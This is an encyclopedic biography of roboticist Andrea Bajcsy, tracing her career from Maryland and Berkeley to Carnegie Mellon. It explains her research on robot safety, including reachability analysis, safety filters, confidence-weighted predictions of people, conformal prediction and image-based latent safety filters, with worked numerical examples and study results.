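# Andrea Bajcsy: career and research on robot safety

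## Education, appointments, collaborators and honors

Andrea Bajcsy (pronounced BYE-chee) is a roboticist and assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, where she leads the Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab, or Intent Lab. She studies the safety of embodied AI, meaning AI systems that act in the physical world through a robot or a vehicle. Her work draws on machine learning and control theory, the mathematics of steering machines.

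Robots that work near people depend on models of what those people will do and want. A self-driving car has to predict where a pedestrian will walk, and a household robot arm has to estimate how its owner wants the cups carried. Engineers increasingly learn such models from data, which never cover everything people do. Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), gives the example of a car in San Francisco that meets a pedestrian playing soccer at the roadside, or someone blocking traffic on purpose. If the car treats its model's predictions as certain, it can plan a dangerous maneuver.

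Throughout her work, Bajcsy has studied how a robot can act safely on models that may be wrong, though the models have changed over the years. In an earlier version of her university profile, she gave her goal as robots that "interact safely despite imperfect human models", a human model being a robot's mathematical prediction of what a person will do or wants. In the current version, she describes a broader set of problems, including robots in the open world, hazards such as tearing, spilling and breaking, and user values that are hard to specify.

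### Maryland and Berkeley

Bajcsy received her bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2016, according to *Andrea Bajcsy* (2024), a biography from the machine-learning conference ICLR. Her earliest publications in the Intent Lab's chronology are unrelated to robots. In 2013 she and two co-authors wrote about ways to depict web images for blind people. In 2015 the same three produced a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology on measuring marginal marks on ballots, which are hard to classify as votes or non-votes. She was also one of fifteen authors on a 2016 review of tactile technology for people with visual impairments and on a 2017 study of an electrostatic touchscreen for students with low vision.

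She then spent six years at the University of California, Berkeley, and finished her doctorate in the summer of 2022. Anca Dragan, who studies how robots interact with people, and Claire Tomlin, a control theorist, co-chaired her thesis committee, which also included Ken Goldberg and Wolfram Burgard. In the acknowledgments, Bajcsy credits Dragan, who took her on as one of her first doctoral students, with teaching her to find the "key insight" of a research project. She says she owes Tomlin her love of dynamical systems and of reachability analysis, the technique on which much of her later work is based. Tomlin's course on linear systems, one of the first Bajcsy took at Berkeley, overwhelmed her, but she went on to take the whole series.

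Her two advisers' labs supplied most of her early collaborators:

- Dylan Losey worked with her on her first doctoral project, together with Marcia O'Malley and Dragan. They studied robot arms that learn from physical corrections, the pushes and pulls by which a person changes what a robot is doing.
- Jaime Fisac, Sylvia Herbert and David Fridovich-Keil were what she calls "the quadcopter gang". With them she flew small drones around walking people and worked on predictions that become more cautious when a person behaves unexpectedly. She and Herbert shared first authorship of a 2019 extension to several robots and several people.
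- Andreea Bobu took up misspecification with her, the case in which none of the explanations a robot can consider is the true one.
- Somil Bansal taught her the details of reachability analysis. They applied it to navigation in unknown environments (2019) and to the prediction of human motion (2020).
- Ran (Thomas) Tian worked with her on robot cars that must judge whether another driver will give way.

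Bajcsy kept working with several of these collaborators after her doctorate. She and Losey have continued to write about robots that influence people over long periods, and she and Fisac coauthored a 2024 paper that connects the safety of generative AI with the safety of control systems.

Bajcsy's 2021 research statement, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, which has the same title as her later thesis, mentions a period outside Berkeley at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The statement sets out her aim of building "introspective robots" that can assess for themselves when to trust a learned human model. In the summer of 2021 she was a research intern at the chip company NVIDIA (NVIDIA, *Andrea Bajcsy*). She wrote a 2022 paper on safety concepts for autonomous vehicles with Marco Pavone and two colleagues she thanks from that internship, Karen Leung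 and Edward Schmerling.

### From Berkeley to Carnegie Mellon

Bajcsy held a postdoctoral position at Berkeley between her doctorate and Carnegie Mellon, though most of her official biographies omit it. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, lists her on his homepage among his former postdoctoral fellows. Their 2024 papers with other researchers include one with Antonio Loquercio on robots that use vision to pursue another agent, one led by Neerja Thakkar on adapting predictions of where people will walk, and one led by Tian on matching what a robot picks out in an image to what its user cares about. Another, with Anastasios Angelopoulos among its authors, proposes a way to keep a robot's decisions safe without assumptions about how its data are distributed.

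The Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon was active by the fall of 2023, when the earliest gathering listed on its website took place. Its robots are a Franka arm called Chai, a four-legged Go1 called Yorkshire and a LoCoBot called Ginger. Bajcsy and Masayoshi Tomizuka of Berkeley jointly advised Tian, a doctoral student who joined NVIDIA's autonomous-driving research group in 2025. Ravi Pandya, who worked on robots that influence people safely and later on guardrails for generative AI, joined the self-driving company Nuro the same year.

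The doctoral students listed on the lab's page roughly divide its current research by topic. Kensuke Nakamura develops safety methods that work from camera images, and Junwon Seo adds estimates of when such methods are unreliable. Yilin Wu works on steering robot controllers that someone else trained. Hyun Joe Jeong has studied robots that propose a safe alternative when they cannot safely do what a person asks.

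Bajcsy has also worked with Henny Admoni, a colleague at the Robotics Institute. With Admoni and the doctoral student Michelle Zhao, she used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error thresholds from past errors and guarantees how often those thresholds fail. They applied it to robots that a person steers by remote control (2024) and then to robots that learn from an expert's occasional feedback (2025). With Admoni and Pranay Gupta, she worked on helping learned controllers handle unfamiliar scenes.

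### Teaching

Bajcsy's graduate course has changed along with her research. In spring 2024, she taught it as a course on robots around people (Bajcsy, 2024, *Models & Algorithms for Interactive Robotics*). A year later, she used the same course number, 16-886, for a class on embodied AI safety. In the opening lecture, she asked groups of students what safety means for a kitchen robot that runs on a language model, or for a drone that helps firefighters (Bajcsy, *Embodied AI Safety*). For that year's programming homework, students computed and extended a safety filter and applied conformal prediction to image classification. The guest lecturers included two researchers from the Toyota Research Institute.

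*Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) has no exams, and its syllabus assigns 60% of the grade to a semester-long project. Students also summarize each assigned paper, answering questions that include what safety "means" in the work and whether it applies to one component or the whole system. The second question matters because a car can crash even if its perception module has an excellent error rate.

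Bajcsy also plans a "robotics red-teaming challenge", in which college students would design safety algorithms for robots and then try to break them. Red-teaming, a practice from cybersecurity, means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. Lindahl (2025), who announced the grant behind the plan, writes that Bajcsy also plans to teach schoolchildren robot programming and troubleshooting, and to work with government and industry on wider use of safe practices.

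### Honors and grants

Bajcsy received a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2016, the year she started at Berkeley, and also held a Berkeley Chancellor's Fellowship. In 2020 her paper with Bobu on misspecification received an honorable mention for the best-paper award of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. Rising Stars in EECS, a program for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science, selected her in 2021. According to her speaker biography for a summer school at KTH, a Swedish university, in 2024 she received a Google Research Scholar Award and was a finalist for a best-paper award in robot control from the IEEE's robotics society.

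Most of the larger grants came in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 Carnegie Mellon announced her NSF CAREER award, a five-year grant for early-career faculty, for a project called "Formalizing Open World Safety for Interactive Robots". In September, Lindahl (2025) reported that she had won a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for "Unifying Uncertainty and Safety for Embodied AI Agents". DARPA's *Young Faculty Award* lists Matthew Marge as her mentor at the agency. The amount of her award is not public, but DARPA's *Young Faculty Award (YFA) 2025* (2024) limited awards in that round to $500,000 over 24 months. A few awardees with exceptional results could receive up to $500,000 more for a third year.

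CMU Robotics Institute (2025) announced in December that Bajcsy and Fernando De la Torre had received an Amazon Research Award. Their project, "Fine Grained Planning Evaluation for VLM Web Agents", is less closely related to robots. These agents carry out tasks on websites using a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes in both images and text. Amazon Science's *63 Amazon Research Award recipients announced* describes the awards as unrestricted money plus credits for Amazon's cloud services.

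Two other grants have no public date. Schmidt Sciences' *Andrea Bajcsy* lists her and Dr. Raghunathan as partners on a project on evaluating the safety of AI systems, under the funder's trustworthy AI program. Samsung's *Recipients* lists her as one of six roboticists in LEAP-U, the company's program for university researchers.

On October 15, 2026, she became one of 20 new Packard Fellows. *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering* (Kohlhaas, 2026), an article written for her university, reports that the fellowship pays $985,834 over five years. The Packard Foundation invites 50 universities to nominate two faculty members each, and a panel of 12 scientists and engineers recommends winners from these nominees to the foundation's board (Packard Foundation, 2026). Fellows may spend the money as they choose, including on equipment, another researcher or child care.

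### Reachability analysis and the safety filter

In the opening lecture of her 2025 course, Bajcsy showed a safety rule that a designer might first write for a car: brake if the car in front is less than one car length away, and otherwise keep driving. The rule ignores speed. One car length is plenty of room in a parking lot, but a car on a highway that waits that long to brake will crash. The designer needs to know which situations make a crash unavoidable, and reachability analysis computes them.

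A robot that rolls straight toward a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs one second to stop. Its average speed during that second is 1 m/s, so it travels 1 m. At that speed, every position less than 1 m from the wall is therefore unsafe, even though the robot hasn't touched anything. From 0.8 m, full braking only slows the robot to about 0.9 m/s before it hits the wall.

For any speed v and braking power a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a). Halving the speed to 1 m/s reduces the distance to 25 cm, and doubling the speed to 4 m/s increases it to 4 m. This robot's state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the unsafe set is every state where d is smaller than v²/(2a). Control theorists also call this set the backward reachable tube, because the calculation starts from the failure and works backward in time to the states that lead to it.

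Few robots move so simply that a formula like this exists. The general method starts from a function ℓ(s) that gives the safety margin in state s, for instance the distance to the wall, with negative values for failure. Each possible plan of action u produces a path through later states, and the smallest margin along that path shows how close the robot comes to failing. The value of a state is the best result that any plan can achieve:

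V(s) = max over u of [ min over t of ℓ(s(t)) ]

A state is in the unsafe set if V(s) is negative. For the robot and the wall, V is d − v²/(2a). At 0.8 m and 2 m/s, V is −0.2, so even with the best plan the robot would need another 20 cm to stop. For most systems, a computer has to find V numerically, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state. Bajcsy's thesis includes a five-dimensional unsafe set for just two cars, one merging near the other.

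A safety filter uses this set. The robot is driven by another controller, which can be anything from a hand-written program to a neural network. Before each command takes effect, the filter checks whether it would carry the robot into the unsafe set. If it would, the filter substitutes the action that best preserves safety, which here is full braking. Otherwise the command goes through unchanged. The filter therefore doesn't intervene until the robot reaches the boundary, 1 m from the wall, where it must brake. A real filter has to act slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. At ten checks a second, the robot travels 20 cm between checks, so the filter must brake the robot whenever it finds it less than 1.2 m from the wall.

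All of this holds only if the model is right. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s² instead of 2. The true stopping distance is then 2 m, and a filter that starts braking 1 m from the wall lets the robot hit it at 1.4 m/s.

The problem is harder when the obstacle is a person instead of a wall. A person who might walk toward the robot at 1 m/s could cover another meter during the second the robot takes to stop, so the robot must start braking 2 m away to be sure of standing still before they meet. If the person is standing still, 1 m would have been enough. Always assuming the worst can make a robot too cautious. In one of the thesis's traffic simulations, a robot car that guarded against everything the other driver could do abandoned a merge even though that driver tended to cooperate.

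## Doubting the robot's model of a person

In her doctoral work, Bajcsy argued that a robot should learn from people but rely on what it has learned only as far as their behavior supports it. Her thesis covers learning what a person wants the robot to do and where a person will go next.

### Learning from a push

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee too high above a table, and the person sitting beside it pushes the arm down. Most arms built to work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring and then return to its planned path when the person lets go. The person has to push again. In papers from 2017 to 2021, Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan treated the push as evidence instead of a disturbance. Someone who pushes the arm probably thinks it is doing the task wrong, and the direction of the push suggests what to change.

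The arm chooses a path by scoring its features, such as its length, the tilt of the cup and the distance from the table. Each feature has a weight, and the planner picks the path with the best weighted total. The person knows the right weights and the robot doesn't. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, gave the arm a way to revise its weights in the middle of a task:

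1. The arm bends its planned path in the direction of the push. The two ends stay fixed and neighboring points move along with the pushed one, which gives a smooth curve.
2. It adds up each feature along the bent path and along the old one.
3. It changes the weights in proportion to the differences.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that.

The third step is the update rule:

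new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of old path)

The number α sets how fast the arm learns. If α is 0.5 and a push raises the score for closeness to the table from 0.3 to 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.1. The new path then runs lower even in places the person never touched, which is the advantage over just adopting the bent path. In a simulation where the user wanted coffee kept away from a laptop, the learning robot took the detour by itself after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path needed more corrections.

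The rule is a shortcut because the ideal method, keeping a probability for every possible set of weights, takes too long for an arm that must respond while someone is holding it. In a simulation simple enough to run both, the rule did only slightly worse than a fuller calculation. Its normalized regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the fuller calculation.

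Ten people from the Berkeley community then tried the rule on a real arm with seven joints. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. The arm started each task with a wrong objective: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Every participant did the three tasks twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that only yielded, in varying order. Losey and colleagues found that people used less force on the learning arm and spent less time pushing it, and that its path came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, participants gave the learning arm an average of 5.1 for how well it understood them, against 1.7 for the yielding arm, and 4.8 against 1.8 for collaboration.

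However, participants did not find the learning arm more predictable. One remarked that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". The researchers had also chosen the objectives and shown participants the path to aim for. So the study tested whether the arm could learn an objective set in advance, which is easier than learning what someone privately prefers.

A push on a seven-jointed arm rarely changes only one thing. Someone who lowers the cup may tilt it by accident, and the rule then changes the weight on tilt too. Bajcsy and her colleagues tried updating only the weight on the feature that each push changed most. In simulations with a clumsy user who tended to pull the cup toward their own body, this cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

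In the second study, twelve people compared the two rules. On one task the arm carried the cup too high, and on the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which rule was running but not how to teach it.

| | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights overall | No significant difference | One at a time was better |
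| Table feature | All at once was better | One at a time was better |
| Cup feature | One at a time was better | One at a time was better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

Participants also reported less need to undo mistakes with the one-at-a-time rule, though they used about as much force and time with either. On the simpler task, however, updating all at once did significantly better on the table feature (p < 0.001). The one-at-a-time rule protected the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but did worse on its height, the one thing the person wanted to change. This may be because the arm learned nothing about height from a push that tilted the cup more than it lowered it. Bajcsy concludes that the restriction helps when several things need correcting, but leaves open whether it helps when only one does.

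Both rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead learns from the connections between several pushes.

### A number for confidence

A robot that predicts where people will walk needs some account of how they choose. Bajcsy and her colleagues borrowed a formula from economics and cognitive science, in which people usually, but not always, do what serves their goal:

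P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action to the person)

If β is 0, every action is equally likely, while a large β means the person almost certainly takes the best one. Researchers often call β a measure of rationality, so that a low value describes an erratic person. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed treating it instead as a measure of how accurate the model is. A pedestrian who veers off the direct route may have a good reason, such as avoiding a coffee spill that the robot's sensors missed. Their robot therefore estimates β while it runs and uses it as a confidence parameter for its own predictions.

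Suppose a step toward the goal has value 1, a step away has value 0, and the robot initially assumes that β is either 0 or 5, with equal probability. The chance of a step toward the goal is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%, if β = 5, and 50% if β = 0. The robot averages the two and predicts a 75% chance that the person will step toward the goal.

The person then steps away from the goal. Such a step has a 50% chance if β is 0 but only a 0.7% chance if β is 5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that β = 5 drops from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 50), or about 1%. The predicted probability that the next step will be toward the goal falls to 51%.

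The robot regains confidence in its model more slowly than it loses it. Each step toward the goal only about doubles the odds that β = 5, so the person must take seven such steps before 5 is the more likely value again. The method in the thesis speeds this up by assuming that at every step β has a small chance of being redrawn from the starting distribution. If that chance is 10%, four steps are enough.

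The robot's planner rejects any path on which the chance of colliding with the person exceeds a threshold, for example 1%. When β falls, the prediction spreads over more of the room, so the planner has to leave more space without a separate instruction to be careful.

To measure the effect, Bajcsy and her colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and flew a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, against the recordings. They compared an estimated β with β fixed at 10 (high confidence) and at 0.05 (low confidence).

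- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions did about equally well.
- When people had to step around a spill that was missing from the robot's map, the drone with the estimated β kept farther from them than either of the others and also reached its own goal sooner.
- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, the three kept similar distances, but the drone with the estimated β was several seconds faster.

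The spill case is the most informative, because a fixed low β did worse there than an estimated one. But the walkers were recorded, so they could not react to the drone as people would in person. The team also demonstrated a real quadcopter flying around a walking person, but made no measured comparison. With β fixed at a high value, the drone did not change course when the pedestrian turned to avoid the spill, and it headed into her path. With an estimated β, it made a small course correction and passed her safely.

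A later version handled several robots and several people. Its predictions did not account for the way pedestrians step around one another, which would have taken a lot of computation to model. When two people stepped around each other in the laboratory, β fell, the predictions widened and one of the two drones waited for a person to pass.

The method does not give a strict guarantee. To save time, the planner treats the risk at a path's riskiest moment as the risk of the whole path. A path with ten moments of 0.9% risk each would pass a 1% threshold, although the total risk could be as high as 9%. Frequent replanning reduces this problem, but Bajcsy acknowledges that the risk estimate can be too low.

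### When no explanation fits

A robot arm can also misread a person in a way that changing its weights can't fix. For example, someone might keep pushing a cup toward the table when the designer never gave the arm a feature for distance from the table. The update rule then changes the weight of some other feature that differs between the pushed path and the old one, perhaps the cup's angle. Bajcsy describes an arm that misread people this way during a household task until it carried coffee mugs at an angle and spilled the coffee.

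This is misspecification. Assigning a probability to each explanation available to the arm doesn't reveal it, because the probabilities add up to 100% even when every explanation fits badly, so the least bad one can look convincing.

In 2020 Bobu, Bajcsy and three colleagues detected such cases by having the arm estimate β together with the weights. If some set of weights makes a push look sensible, β is high and the arm learns as before. If no set does, β is low and the arm learns little from the push. In their tests, β was significantly higher for pushes that the arm's features could explain than for pushes they could not. An arm with a fixed β made sizable updates in both cases, and in one example its path began to oscillate.

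They also tried the idea on full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm through a whole movement. When people steered around a laptop, for which the arm had a feature, the arm found the right explanation with high confidence. When they steered around their own bodies, for which it had no feature, its confidence was mostly low. But some of these movements also happened to avoid the laptop. The arm inferred from one of them that the person cared about the laptop, and its confidence stayed low only when it pooled all the demonstrations.

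So β stays high when a wrong explanation happens to fit what the person does. Bajcsy and her co-authors expect this to happen more often as robots consider more explanations, because at least one explanation will usually fit a single push. Exposing the error then takes much more input from the person. Even when β does fall, it shows only that the model is missing something, without identifying what.

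### Should a robot assume the worst?

One objection to using these probabilities is that a robot doesn't need a correct model of a person's intentions if it stays out of every place the person could reach. On this view, only worst-case prediction is safe, and a robot that relies on anything less risks injuring the person.

Bajcsy agrees that a guarantee fixed in advance requires assuming the worst case, but says this can leave the robot no room to move. The quadcopter tests assumed a room 3.66 m square and a person walking at about 1 m/s. Within two seconds, a person starting in the middle of that room can reach any part of it except the corners, so a drone that has to avoid all those places cannot cross the room.

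Her alternative, published in 2020 with Bansal and others, uses the model of the person only to rule out very unlikely actions. The robot drops every action whose probability is below a cutoff, such as a density of 0.02, and guards against all the rest as if they were equally likely. It therefore prepares for a left turn whether the model gives that turn a 10% or a 40% chance. The program also revises the odds of each goal along every predicted route, because a person who has just stepped toward one door is more likely to take the next step in the same direction.

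The team tested this with a wheeled robot whose model included two possible destinations for a person. The person instead walked to a point midway between them. With worst-case prediction, the robot had to leave the test area to avoid the person. With ordinary probabilistic prediction, it predicted that the person would turn toward one of the known goals, and the two collided. With Bajcsy's method, it changed course early and reached its goal. In simulations where people walked more or less directly to a known goal, the robot using Bajcsy's method avoided an area about 45% as large as with worst-case prediction and about twice as large as with ordinary prediction.

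The reply addresses the complaint about wrong probabilities better than the demand for a guarantee. A person can still do something the robot has ruled out, and the cutoff sets how much of that risk the designer accepts.

For cars, Bajcsy and Tian combined the cutoff with the confidence parameter, β. Their safety filter ignores maneuvers that a cooperative driver would be very unlikely to make, which shrinks the unsafe set and lets the robot car merge. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, β falls and the filter returns to the full worst-case set. In one simulated encounter, a version without β did not detect the change and crashed.

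### How fast a robot can learn

A robot car at an intersection may have little time to resolve its uncertainty about what another driver will do. Suppose the car has to turn left while an oncoming driver may either go straight or turn. It can start with a cautious plan that suits both possibilities and later commit to a plan for one of them, but this requires estimating when it will have observed enough to choose.

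In chapter 7 of her thesis, Bajcsy uses reachability analysis to calculate how long the robot's estimate of another driver can take to reach a given confidence, such as 90%. She treats the estimate as part of the system's state, alongside the other car's position, and the driver's actions as the controls that change that state. Assuming the driver tries to help the robot learn gives the shortest possible time, and assuming the driver tries to confuse it gives the longest.

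In simulations, a car that committed after a hand-picked 0.33 seconds, starting from even odds on the other driver's two possible intentions, typically crashed, overlapping the other car by an average of 0.76 m at their closest point. A car that waited for the computed worst-case time kept an average gap of 0.55 m and finished about 3.4 m from its goal, compared with 6.9 m for a car that guarded against both intentions throughout. The worst case still depends on the model, because it excludes actions that the model gives too low a probability under either intention.

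The same calculation shows how quickly the confidence parameter can react. In a simulated bookstore, a robot needed at least 0.9 seconds to detect that its model of a pedestrian was wrong, and up to 2.7 seconds in the most cramped spots. Detection takes longer there because a person hemmed in by shelves has few ways to move, and most of them are consistent with heading for the door.

### Caution without a model of people

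Conformal prediction requires no assumptions about why people act as they do. Suppose a robot has made 99 predictions of where a person would be one second later and recorded how far off each one was. It sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 40 cm. A circle of that radius around the next prediction will contain the person at least 95% of the time, however crude the predictions are. But this holds only if the next case comes from the same statistical distribution as the earlier ones. People react to robots, so a change in the robot's behavior may also change its prediction errors.

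*Conformal Decision Theory* (2024), which the Intent Lab lists with Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and Bajcsy as equal first authors, removes that requirement. The robot keeps one number, λ, for how boldly it acts, and adjusts it after every step:

new λ = old λ + η × (ε − loss)

The loss might be 1 if the robot came too close to someone and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses ε, the average loss to allow, and η, which scales the adjustments to λ. With ε at 5%, each close call lowers λ by 0.95η and each uneventful step raises it by 0.05η, so 19 uneventful steps offset one close call, a rate of one in 20. Over a long run, the average loss therefore approaches 5% or less, whatever the people around the robot do, as long as acting cautiously enough keeps losses low.

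The guarantee covers the average and not any particular step. Over 1,000 steps, a 5% target allows about 50 close calls, and they may come in a row. The robot becomes more careful only after a loss has occurred, which is too late if the loss is a serious injury. Caution also may not help, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still, whatever the value of λ.

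## Safety beyond avoiding collisions

Bajcsy argues that spilling, tearing and breaking things are robot safety failures too, although engineers often equate safety with avoiding collisions. She also argues that these failures are much harder to write down as equations. A robot's safety margin near a wall is its distance from the wall, but no such formula exists for how close an open bag of candy is to spilling. That depends on how the bag is folded, where the candy lies inside it and how fast the robot lifts it.

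In her talk "Towards Open World Robot Safety" and in the announcements of her NSF, DARPA and Packard awards, Bajcsy argues that robot safety involves more than avoiding collisions. An open world is an environment, such as a home, where designers cannot list every hazard in advance. She thinks nuanced safe behavior there requires equally nuanced representations of the world.

### Computing an unsafe set from images

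Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed the latent safety filter. It still relies on reachability analysis, but it learns from recordings what an engineer would otherwise write by hand: how the world responds to the robot, and what counts as a failure. For a Franka arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles, they built the filter in five steps:

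1. They made 1,300 recordings of the arm. In 1,000 of them it moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled candy on the table.
2. They trained a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after each possible action. It makes its predictions in a latent space, a compressed numerical description of the camera images.
3. They marked by hand the images that showed a spill.
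4. They trained a classifier on the latent descriptions of these images. Its output, ℓ(z), is positive if the state z looks safe and negative if it looks like a spill. It takes the place of the distance to the wall.
5. They computed the unsafe set inside the world model and used it to run a safety filter.

The fifth step solves the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

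Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The value of a state, V(z), is the lower of ℓ(z), which measures how safe the state looks now, and the best value the robot can reach with its next action. Suppose the arm has just jerked up the bottom of the bag. No candy has fallen yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.8, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. V(z) is therefore −0.2, which puts the current state in the unsafe set.

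Each state in the bag experiment consists of 98,304 numbers, far too many to compute V exactly, so the researchers approximated it with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The trials took place inside the world model, so they caused no further real spills, and nobody had to show the robot how to rescue a bag. On the real arm, the filter checks the proposed action 15 times a second. It takes over if the predicted next state has a value of 0.3 or less, which leaves some room for error.

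### Tests with a car, blocks and candy

The researchers first simulated a car steering around a round obstacle, a problem small enough for a computer to solve exactly. They chose 250 starting points from which the car could avoid a crash. A safety controller that received only images and the car's heading succeeded from 240 of them, while one that received the exact position succeeded from 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

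In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a ban on contact would have been the wrong rule. The team compared the latent safety filter with SQRL, a method that estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions above a chosen threshold. Each version made 50 attempts:

| | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
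|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the candy bag, the team deliberately trained a bad controller on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. When the bag was open, this controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained controller dropped one Skittle in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked when a person steered the arm. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed side-to-side movements and allowed a grasp at the open end.

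The filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic M&Ms, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder, which compresses the images, captured the similarity between the M&Ms and Skittles bags, while the world model had learned only how Skittles bags move.

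### Unfamiliar situations

The M&Ms were out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and a world model's predictions about such cases can be badly wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy give the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of the two forbidden regions. When the car drove toward that region, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe spot. A filter computed from such predictions would let the car keep going.

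Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the same next state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where data are missing. UNISafe measures this disagreement, u, and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold, ε, from familiar recordings. The safety margin then becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where κ is a scaling factor. If κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and u is 0.7, the margin is −0.2, however safe the state looks to the classifier. Unfamiliar states therefore count as failures, and the reachability analysis finds actions that keep the robot from drifting into them.

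The team tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the original latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original filter, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. On a real arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the original filter.

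The statistical guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags a familiar movement as unfamiliar. It cannot ensure that UNISafe catches unfamiliar movements, because the researchers have no examples of those to calibrate it with.

### Hazards the sensors miss

Some hazards are not visible in camera images. Bajcsy gives the candy bag failure as an example, because the cameras could not see the bag's opening. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With a filter built from ordinary camera images, it left the pan on the heat in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

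The researchers then removed the thermal camera from the robot but kept its images for training. The world model received only ordinary images and had to predict the thermal ones too. The arm now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The filter had learned in training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but its timing stayed poor because ordinary images don't show the temperature.

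In a second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full. Using images alone, the world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made that mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to lower the threshold for intervening, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. With this change, both versions spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. The camera-only version matched the other's spill rate mostly by stopping the robot more often. It allowed 18% of harmless pours with an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the version with touch.

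### Hazards chosen after training

In the original method, the classifier fixes what counts as a failure, so a new hazard requires a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the hazard with a picture while the robot is in use. The filter measures how closely the current scene resembles the picture and keeps the resemblance below a failure threshold set by conformal prediction. During training, any image in the data can serve as the hazard, which prepares the filter for many possible requests.

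They tested AnySafe on a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush, and gave AnySafe a picture of where the chocolates must not go. In 30 replayed sweeps, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden spot less than 2% of the time. For comparison, the team trained three ordinary latent filters, each for one region of the table. When the forbidden spot lay between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the three filters did.

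These hazards were all positions on a table, and the researchers used object positions in 300 labeled recordings to train the filter to recognize similar scenes. It is less clear how they would label degrees of similarity between spills or tears. AnySafe also assumes that the user's picture shows something that appeared in the world model's training data.

### Gentler overrides

The original filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, which can prevent a spill but leave the robot unable to finish its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) replaced this abrupt switch with small corrections. Their filter, LatentCBF, picks the action closest to the intended one that keeps the next safety value at or above a set fraction of the current value, so the robot can approach the unsafe set only gradually. If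 the fraction is 0.85 and the current value is 1, the value may fall to 0.85 at the next step and to about 0.72 at the one after.

This did not work with the existing classifiers because their output jumps almost straight from safe to failed. The safety value barely changes until a spill is close, so the filter cannot rank one action as slightly safer than another. The researchers used the same labels as before but trained the classifier so that its output changes gradually between safe and failed examples. They also included the ordinary controller's actions when training the safety value, because training only on avoiding spills may never include lifting a bag.

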